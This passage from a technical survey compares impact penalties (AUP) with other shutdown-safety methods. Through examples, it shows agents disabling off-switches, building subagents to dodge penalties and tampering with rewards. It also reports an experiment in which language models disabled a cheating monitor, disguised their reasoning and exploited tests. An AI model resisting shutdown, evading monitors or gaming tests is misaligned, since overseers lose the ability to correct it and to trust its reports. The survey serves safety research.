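
Let V(s) be the most primary reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, which is the highest Q-value in that state. The new penalty is

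λ · max(V after a − V after ∅, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The numerator leaves out the reward for the current step, so the agent can collect rewards without penalty as long as it doesn't improve its position. Decreases don't count, because a cautious agent will often pass up ways to do better on its own goal. The denominator is the amount the agent would lose by wasting one step. Turner chose it because the old scale grew with the agent's power, which shrank the penalty for an agent that was already powerful. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already the best choice, so the agent does nothing.

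In the three-square world, with γ = 0.9, V is 9 in square 1 and 10 in squares 2 and 3. Stepping right from square 1 raises V by 1. Dividing this by 0.9, the amount lost by wasting a step there, gives a penalty of about 1.11λ. Stepping right from square 2 earns the reward but leaves V at 10, so it has no penalty.

Turner tried the formula in Correction. Under the earlier one-step version with auxiliary rewards, the agent had left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. Under the new version, it disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less.

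This apparently large improvement has another possible explanation, based on algebra that is not in Turner's post. Whenever neither the best action nor the no-op earns anything immediately, V(s) is γ times V after the best action, and Q(s, ∅) is γ times V after the no-op. The fraction then reduces to 1/γ. With γ close to 1, the best action always has a penalty of about λ, whether it disables the off-switch or crosses an empty square. A goal worth 1 that takes eight such steps is therefore worth about 1 − 8λ after penalties, which reaches zero at λ = 0.125. If the route in Correction has about eight penalised steps, the agent gave up because the goal was far away, and would have done so without an off-switch too.

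The formula does distinguish between two actions available at the same moment. If seizing control would raise V by 10 and an ordinary step would raise it by 0.1, the ordinary step incurs a hundredth of the penalty. But this protection is relative. One reader pointed out that an agent could arrange to have an extremely good option available at some moment, which would make the penalty for a merely large gain in power small at that moment.

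The example with three squares and a wire shows a further limit. When shutdown is certain, cutting the wire is still worth 9 before the penalty, and staying is worth 1. The new penalty for cutting the wire is 1.25λ, so the agent cuts it unless λ exceeds 6.4.

Armstrong and another reader, Ofer, found that subagents get around the new formula as well. The builder can program the subagent to restrain the builder for one turn before starting work if the subagent is finished on time, but to start at once if it is finished one turn late. The builder can then attain the same primary reward whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so building incurs no penalty. Turner had argued that a subagent that kept the penalty at zero would ruin the builder's ability to achieve its own goal. Armstrong replied that the subagent only has to cripple the builder, so that all the builder's actions are equivalent,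 and can then pursue the goal itself. Turner largely accepted the general point that an agent can undermine the penalty by restricting its own future actions.

### Krakovna's and Shah's objections

Krakovna objected that the revision gave up AUP's original purpose. Random auxiliary rewards protect many features of the world, some of which people care about, whereas the agent's own reward protects only what the agent needs, and the revised formula doesn't penalize decreases even in that. She imagined an AI system tasked with designing viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because reading them makes it better at its task. It wouldn't discourage the system from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because the pandemic doesn't help it design viruses.

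Turner agreed that the new version would do badly on side effects in environments such as SafeLife, but he was concerned with a superintelligent agent. He expected such an agent to avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. He thought the priority was to stop it from taking that power away. Krakovna doubted that catastrophes depend so much on power, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world, and a capable system could trigger one by mistake.

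She also expected that trading off the reward against the ability to earn it would produce a useless agent, which does nothing when λ is high and maximises its reward when λ is low. The calculation for Correction supports this expectation, at least where the agent has only one good route. She proposed a test to rule out this problem, with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. A successful penalty should produce the first outcome for some value of λ, instead of switching directly between the other two. Correction can't show whether this happens, and it was the only environment in which Turner had tried the formula.

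Shah objected to using the agent's expectations for its own reward to measure power. Auxiliary rewards are a reasonable proxy because the agent isn't pursuing them, so its ability to achieve them can rise or fall as it acts. But a perfect planner in a predictable world already knows how much of its own reward it will achieve, so carrying out the plan never changes that expectation. Any penalty must come from comparing the plan with something less capable, such as a wasted step. Shah thought the result resembled simpler proposals in which an agent settles for a good enough outcome, and that it had lost AUP's main advantage.

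Turner defended the idea behind the formula with the example of a factory manager. The manager's employer wants plenty of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for expanding production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Shah asked whether repairing a machine, making staff work longer or switching to better steel would count as expanding capacity. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and left them open. He later acknowledged that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, though he remained slightly more optimistic about this approach for superintelligent agents.

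### Can an impact measure be value-free, safe and useful?

Shah had made a broader claim in response to the 2018 post, that no impact measure can at once be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and leave the agent able to do useful things. A penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op meets the first two conditions, since the agent never does anything. That penalty also satisfied nearly all the criteria on Turner's list, which didn't require the agent to be useful.

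The reasoning is that beneficial and harmful plans can have equally large effects. Shah's example was designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that AUP would either prevent an agent from designing one or allow some other plan that leads to catastrophe, because a formula without information about values cannot reliably separate beneficial plans from harmful ones.

Turner pointed to approval incentives as a way around the conflict. Shah welcomed them but replied that the measure would then partly depend on human values after all. It would also prevent the agent from doing some things people want. For example, the agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if it knew that everyone wanted it to.

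Shah said he had not proved his claim, and Turner warned against declaring something impossible when one person had worked on it for two months. Shah then made the more modest claim that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain how it escapes the conflict. AUP has only a partial answer, which is to lower λ gradually. Turner showed that this avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans have much larger penalties than useful ones, for example ten times as large. Shah disputes that such a gap exists. The gap may also vary from task to task, because a long, harmless job can accumulate more penalties than a short, dangerous one.

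### Wider pessimism and the replies

Some researchers doubted that even a good impact measure would help much. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research because he valued the way Turner worked, but thought impact measures were unlikely to bring much progress on the central problems of alignment. In response, Turner asked critics for their reasons and listed several himself. An impact measure doesn't specify what people value. It takes extra computation and training time, so competitors have a reason to omit it. It also fails as a collective safeguard if even one developer sets the penalty too low.

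Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether low impact is the right aim. People may want AI systems to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and help them manage rapid change. Systems that did this well would have enormous effects, so people could not tell success from disaster by the size of the effects. He thought low impact would matter most if everyone had agreed not to transform the world quickly and feared doing so by accident, a situation he considered unlikely.

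This objection is weaker for shutdown, since people may want to stop a system however large its intended effects are. But AUP uses the same penalty to limit a system's effects and to discourage it from disabling its off switch, so lowering λ to permit large beneficial effects also weakens the protection for the switch.

One respondent in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started, argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts can be solved separately. The respondent expected an aligned agent to limit its impact, but didn't think that solving how to limit impact would by itself bring alignment closer.

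Turner and Armstrong drew opposite lessons from the history of the field. Turner said critics had repeatedly claimed to find a problem that doomed AUP, but the problem had usually turned out to be a design choice he could change. Armstrong replied that he had usually found a way to break the impact measures that people repeatedly said would work. He gave AUP some credit because it had been harder to break than most and because the restriction on losing power had survived his attack.

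At the end of his 2020 series, Turner gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. He gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves the problem of ordinary side effects for agents below human level across a very wide range of real tasks.

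## Combining or replacing AUP with methods made for shutdown

Turner thought AUP was more likely to work for ordinary side effects than for preventing catastrophe. A designer could therefore use AUP only for side effects and choose another method for the off-switch. Several such methods exist, but none satisfies all four items on the checklist, and AUP could fill some of the gaps.

### Utility indifference

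Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. The agent receives a compensating reward if someone presses the shutdown button, and the designer sets the amount so that the agent expects the same total with or without a press. Soares and colleagues define the compensation for an early action a as

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N measures how well the agent performs in normal operation, and U_S measures how well it shuts down. The agent's total utility is U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and U_S + f(a) if it is.

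In the earlier example, normal operation is worth 10 and the agent can give up 1 to lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. If a proper shutdown is worth 2, then without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and interfering is worth 8.3, so the agent interferes. With compensation, an agent that leaves the button alone receives 8 after a press, so its total is 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If it interferes, normal operation is worth only 9 and the compensation falls to 7, so its total is 9 either way, 1 less than if it had left the button alone. The agent also shuts down properly after a press, because its compensation is fixed by then and only U_S still depends on what it does.

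The agent will give up no utility to change the chance of a press, but it also behaves as though no press will come. In the earlier example of the agent that writes software for heavy machinery, making the machines obey a stop signal lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.99, and leaving the signal out lowers the value of shutdown from 2 to −100. If the agent leaves the signal out, the compensation rises to 110 and the total is still 10. The total with the signal is only 9.99, so the agent leaves it out. For the same reason, it will give up no utility to keep the button working or to make sure that a sudden stop doesn't injure bystanders, however heavily U_S penalises the injury.

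The formula can even give the agent a reason to cause a button press. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises the expected value of normal operation given no press to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

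Causal indifference, a variant from 2016, corrects much of this. The agent imagines that something outside its control has set the instruction, once to "continue" and once to "shut down", and chooses the plan with the best combined score. The arm no longer helps, because the coin is still fair in the imagined world without a press. With equal weights, fitting the stop signal scores 9.99 + 2 = 11.99 and omitting it scores 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent fits it. Carey and Everitt point out that the agent still has no incentive to keep its operators properly informed, so they may not know when to press.

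### What AUP could add to indifference

An obedient agent can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by ensuring that switching it off would cause a disaster. Carey and Everitt therefore require caution: shutting the agent down must never leave people worse off in expectation than a neutral level. They name AUP as one way to promote caution without precise knowledge of what people value.

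If an indifference method protected the off-switch, AUP could better discourage actions that would make shutdown dangerous. The designer could drop the convention that every attainable utility is zero after shutdown, and use auxiliary rewards that keep scoring the world after the agent is off. The rollouts could then simulate an actual power cut, and AUP would penalize a crane for lifting a load that it would drop on someone if it lost power.

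The designer could also count only decreases in attainable utility, but this would give up AUP's restraint on gains in power.

AUP could also discourage an indifferent agent from breaking its shutdown button, if the penalty is calculated using the real chance of a press. If the penalty instead uses the agent's working assumption that no one will press the button, breaking it changes nothing and has no penalty. Adding an auxiliary reward for every step in which the button works would stop the penalty from depending on the chance of a press. Neither version would make the agent repair a broken button. AUP helps less with subagents, because of the loophole Armstrong found.

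### Nayebi's five ordered objectives

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University combined AUP with separate objectives for shutdown in 2025, and presented the design at a workshop in January 2026. In the basic model in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, an assistant has a possible action in mind. It can act at once, which disables the off-switch, it can wait for a human to allow the action or switch it off, or it can switch itself off. Five objectives score its choice:

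1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: minus any change, compared with doing nothing, in the expected chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, otherwise −1.
4. Low impact: minus an AUP penalty between 0 and 1.
5. The task: a score between −B and B.

The AUP penalty allows for an assistant that is unsure what state the world is in. For auxiliary rewards u₁ to uₖ, it is

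Penalty = average of |E[uᵢ after doing nothing] − E[uᵢ after the action]|

Suppose the assistant is about to crush a box and thinks there is a 30% chance that a vase is inside. An auxiliary reward of 1 for an intact vase has an expected value of 1 if the assistant does nothing and 0.7 if it crushes the box. If three other auxiliary rewards don't change, the penalty is 0.3/4 = 0.075. This formula compares the expected auxiliary rewards in the next state, while Turner's compares what the agent could achieve from there, so a designer who uses this one and wants to protect future options has to choose auxiliary rewards that measure them.

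The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart to act as a ranking. Suppose the weights are 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1, with B = 1 and a smallest possible non-zero AUP penalty of 0.1. An assistant that waits scores 100 − 50 − 40 − 1 = 9 even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible on its task. An assistant that acts without permission scores at most −100 + 50 + 1 = −49, even if it is honest, harmless and as successful as possible, so waiting is always better. Similarly, the smallest non-zero AUP penalty lowers the total by 4, while the task can change it by at most 2.

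### Why AUP comes fourth

With AUP alone, disabling the switch has almost no penalty if the agent thinks a lasting shutdown is unlikely. Nayebi's switch-access score is −1 for breaking a working switch, whether or not anyone plans to use the switch. Deference also covers cases in which AUP works against the operators, such as the robot in the locked warehouse. An agent that puts deference first could open the door on request, if the designer extends "waiting for permission" to obeying such requests.

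That leaves AUP to handle harm that the human may fail to notice. A truthful message can omit something important, and the human may then approve a destructive action.

When low impact ranks strictly above the task, however, no success on the task can make up for even the smallest penalty, which is like setting λ close to infinity in ordinary AUP. Most useful work changes something, so the assistant might do very little. Nayebi suggests ignoring penalties below a threshold τ when very small ones cause difficulties. This would also leave room for useful work, but the designer would have to choose τ well, just as designers of ordinary AUP have to choose λ or N.

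### What Nayebi's theorems prove

Theorem 1 states that with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, incurs no AUP penalty and otherwise does its task. This assumes that waiting is always possible and that the switch works when the human uses it. An earlier version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* derives switch access from the fact that waiting never disables the switch, so the second objective adds nothing to that proof.

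The assistant is also not indifferent to the human's answer, because in the last step of the same proof it chooses among truthful, minimum-impact messages according to how the human's reply will affect its task. Although it can't lie to avoid shutdown, it can select the true statements most likely to earn approval.

Theorem 2 allows for imperfect learning and planning. The probability of failure is at most a constant times the total error, which is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned reward. The constant depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, it is about 0.53, so a total error of 0.1 allows a failure probability of up to about 5%.

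Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds, where the assistant might give up deference now for more reward later. To prevent this, the safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The earlier version of the paper gives a best-case limit of γ = 1/3 and suggests capping rewards for more patient agents. The actual limit must be lower. The margin for low impact is smaller than that objective's own weight, and the three weights above it are larger, so the sum of the weights is more than four times the margin. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. At that value, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. Unless capping the rewards works, the theorem doesn't cover patient agents, which have the most to gain from avoiding shutdown. The proof doesn't show how to cap rewards without also shrinking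 the margins.

Another part of Theorem 3 limits the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi represents by a meter running from 0 to 1. Even if the assistant never fails, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ′ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ′²/(2T)). With λ′ = 0.5 and T = 100, the bound is 99.9%, which gives almost no reassurance.

The design meets the criterion on subagents by assuming that any assistant the first one creates inherits the same five objectives. This does not settle how to recognise a subagent the assistant builds by some other route. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps remain possible.

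These results also weaken the case against AUP based on Nayebi's theorem that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five criteria. Nayebi's own assistant design adds its five scores into one number and maximises the discounted sum of that number over time. The theorem's proof relies on an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. A sufficiently patient assistant with the five objectives would also take that action if it were available, so the theorem shows a reward-tampering problem that both designs share.

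### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* changes an existing goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and other updates. It first gives the agent a way to refuse updates that takes no time or effort, so the agent has no reason to spend time disabling buttons or deceiving people. The designer then rewards each action with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and considers only the reward for that choice. The reward still accounts for long-term consequences because the values under the original goal include them.

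The method can be applied to the agent in square 3 whose operator is about to press the button, with γ = 0.9.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and accept shutdown | 1 | 10 + δ |
| Stay and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Cut the wire, accept any request | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Cut the wire, refuse any request | 9 | 9 |

The agent stays and accepts shutdown. It receives δ for being willing to accept, even if no request comes, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke one. Hudson proves that, until someone requests an update, the transformed agent does as well on its original goal as before. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent's keeping that goal, and that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal. The transformed agent also lets people override an action halfway through.

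The guarantee covers only update channels the designer has specified, and only cases where the agent must give something up to prevent an update. For example, an agent that starts in square 1 passes through square 2 on its way to square 3, so it cuts the wire without giving anything up. Hudson recommends building the update system so that the agent always has to give something up to disrupt it. He also suggests adding methods such as AUP, because an agent may prevent its own shutdown by accident or do a lot of damage before anyone can request a change.

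A designer could combine the methods by transforming a reward that already includes an AUP penalty. The penalty compares two runs, and both should then assume that the agent refuses updates. Otherwise the penalty would count refusal as a side effect and distort the values that the transformation relies on. The transformed agent has no reason to prepare for an interruption, so AUP would also have to discourage plans that become dangerous when someone stops them.

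An extension penalises actions that create incorrigible subagents. It assumes that the designer can list those actions, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work. He suggests that the list could include, in the short term, training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, rewards for receiving updates, and forced acceptance of updates. In the grid world with two shutdown squares, the agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised square and accept shutdown from the authorised one. The transformed agent usually did this, and the others almost never did. In a second world, the agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour. Large rewards for updates worked nearly as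 well, but they sometimes made the agent ignore ripe fruit next to it and seek out supervised fruit.

A third experiment tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the transformation leaves the underlying goal unchanged. They received the new goal only as an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that training would instil it.

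### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent prefers some runs to others if they last equally long, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Here, having no preference means that the agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one. It should then do its task well for as long as it operates, without using any resources to operate for longer.

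To train this behaviour, the designer groups many short episodes into a series and reduces the reward for whichever length the agent has chosen most often. For example, if there are two possible lengths, the reduction factor is 0.9, and six of the first eight episodes were long, then the agent's reward in another long episode is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, and its reward in a short one by 0.9⁻² = 1.23. The agent can't alternate between lengths, because it can't see how many episodes have passed or what it chose in them. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much reward as it can in either case.

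Thornley and colleagues tested this in nine small grid worlds. In their main example, an episode lasts four moves, and pressing a button adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in four moves and 3 in eight. Ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and collected the best available coin whether they pressed it or not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. In another world, the value of one coin ranged from a tenth of the other's to ten times as much. The agents came to favour the episode length that offered the more valuable coin, but still chose the other length at least about 11% of the time.

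An agent that delays its shutdown half the time may not seem very safe. Thornley replies that real agents rarely choose between certain outcomes and instead choose between actions that make shutdown more or less likely. He expects an agent trained this way to give up nothing to change those odds. The experiments measured how randomly the agents chose, but did not test whether they would give up anything to influence shutdown.

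Hudson argues that a 2025 version of the proposal can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility. An agent that compares only runs of equal length treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

Temporary halts are another difficulty. If an agent would shut down at step 1,000 whether or not it accepted a ten-step pause, both runs have the same length, so the agent may prefer the one without the pause and have a reason to prevent the interruption. The designer could count only active steps, but would then have to keep the agent neutral about every possible pause. AUP could still limit side effects within each run, but its auxiliary rewards should not depend on the agent staying on, or the penalty would make the agent prefer the run length it expects by default.

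### Uncertainty about human preferences

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent a reason to want human correction. The agent tries to do what the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose its planned action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, and shutdown is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 5 if the human stops the agent only when the action is bad, so the agent defers. Ryan Carey objected in 2018, in an argument that Carey and Everitt summarise, that an agent with inaccurate initial beliefs may ignore the human. If it wrongly assigns a 99.9% chance to the action being good, and believes that the human presses the button by mistake 5% of the time, it expects to do better by acting. Designers most need an off-switch when they have made this kind of error. The agent may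 also disobey a human it considers irrational. AUP's advantage is that its penalty does not depend on whether the agent thinks the human is right.

### Comparison with AUP

The table compares the methods on the four items of the checklist. The entries for AUP refer to the version with rollouts.

| Method | Acceptance | Indifference | Interruption | Harmless stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | If it foresees the shutdown and the penalty is large enough | No, it defends the expected default | Long halts more reliably than short ones | Partly, within the rollout |
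| Utility indifference | Yes, if it can still shut down when the press comes | Only partly, as the coin example shows | The basic model has only one shutdown | No reason to prepare |
| Nayebi's objectives | Yes, under the assumptions of the theorems | No, it still tries to win approval truthfully | The model has no temporary halt | Partly, through the AUP penalty |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes, through specified channels | Yes, except where prevention is free | Yes, through specified channels | Only if the original goal provides for it |
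| Same-length preferences | Likely, if neutrality carries over from training | Intended, but untested when influence has a price | May resist a pause that leaves the run length unchanged | Not addressed |
| Off-switch game | While it is uncertain and trusts the human | No, it wants whatever it thinks the human wants | Depends on its beliefs about the human | Only if it knows that people value it |

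The methods also require different knowledge in advance:

| Method | The button | What humans want | A model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | No description needed | Not needed, though auxiliary rewards must cover what matters | Needed for rollouts |
| Utility indifference | What counts as a press | A definition of good shutdown behaviour | Needed to calculate the compensation |
| Nayebi's objectives | How to tell whether the switch works | Not needed for deference, though a human must judge each action | Needed for the switch and AUP scores |
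| Corrigibility transformation | Which channels are authorised | Not needed | Not needed if the agent can learn accurate values |
| Same-length preferences | Only when each run ends | Not needed | Not needed for the training method |
| Off-switch game | How the human can intervene | Initial beliefs that allow for the true preferences | Needed, including how the human makes mistakes |

AUP's main advantage here is that nobody has to tell the agent what its off-switch looks like. If an operator reaches for a power cable instead of the official button, the corrigibility transformation gives no guarantee, because the cable is not an authorised channel. AUP can still penalise the agent for protecting the cable, as long as its model predicts that pulling it will switch the agent off. A designer who uses another method for the official button may therefore want to keep AUP as a backup, with a small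 penalty for avoiding shutdown. The penalty would have to be weak enough not to stop the agent from opening the door to an operator who asks to come in.
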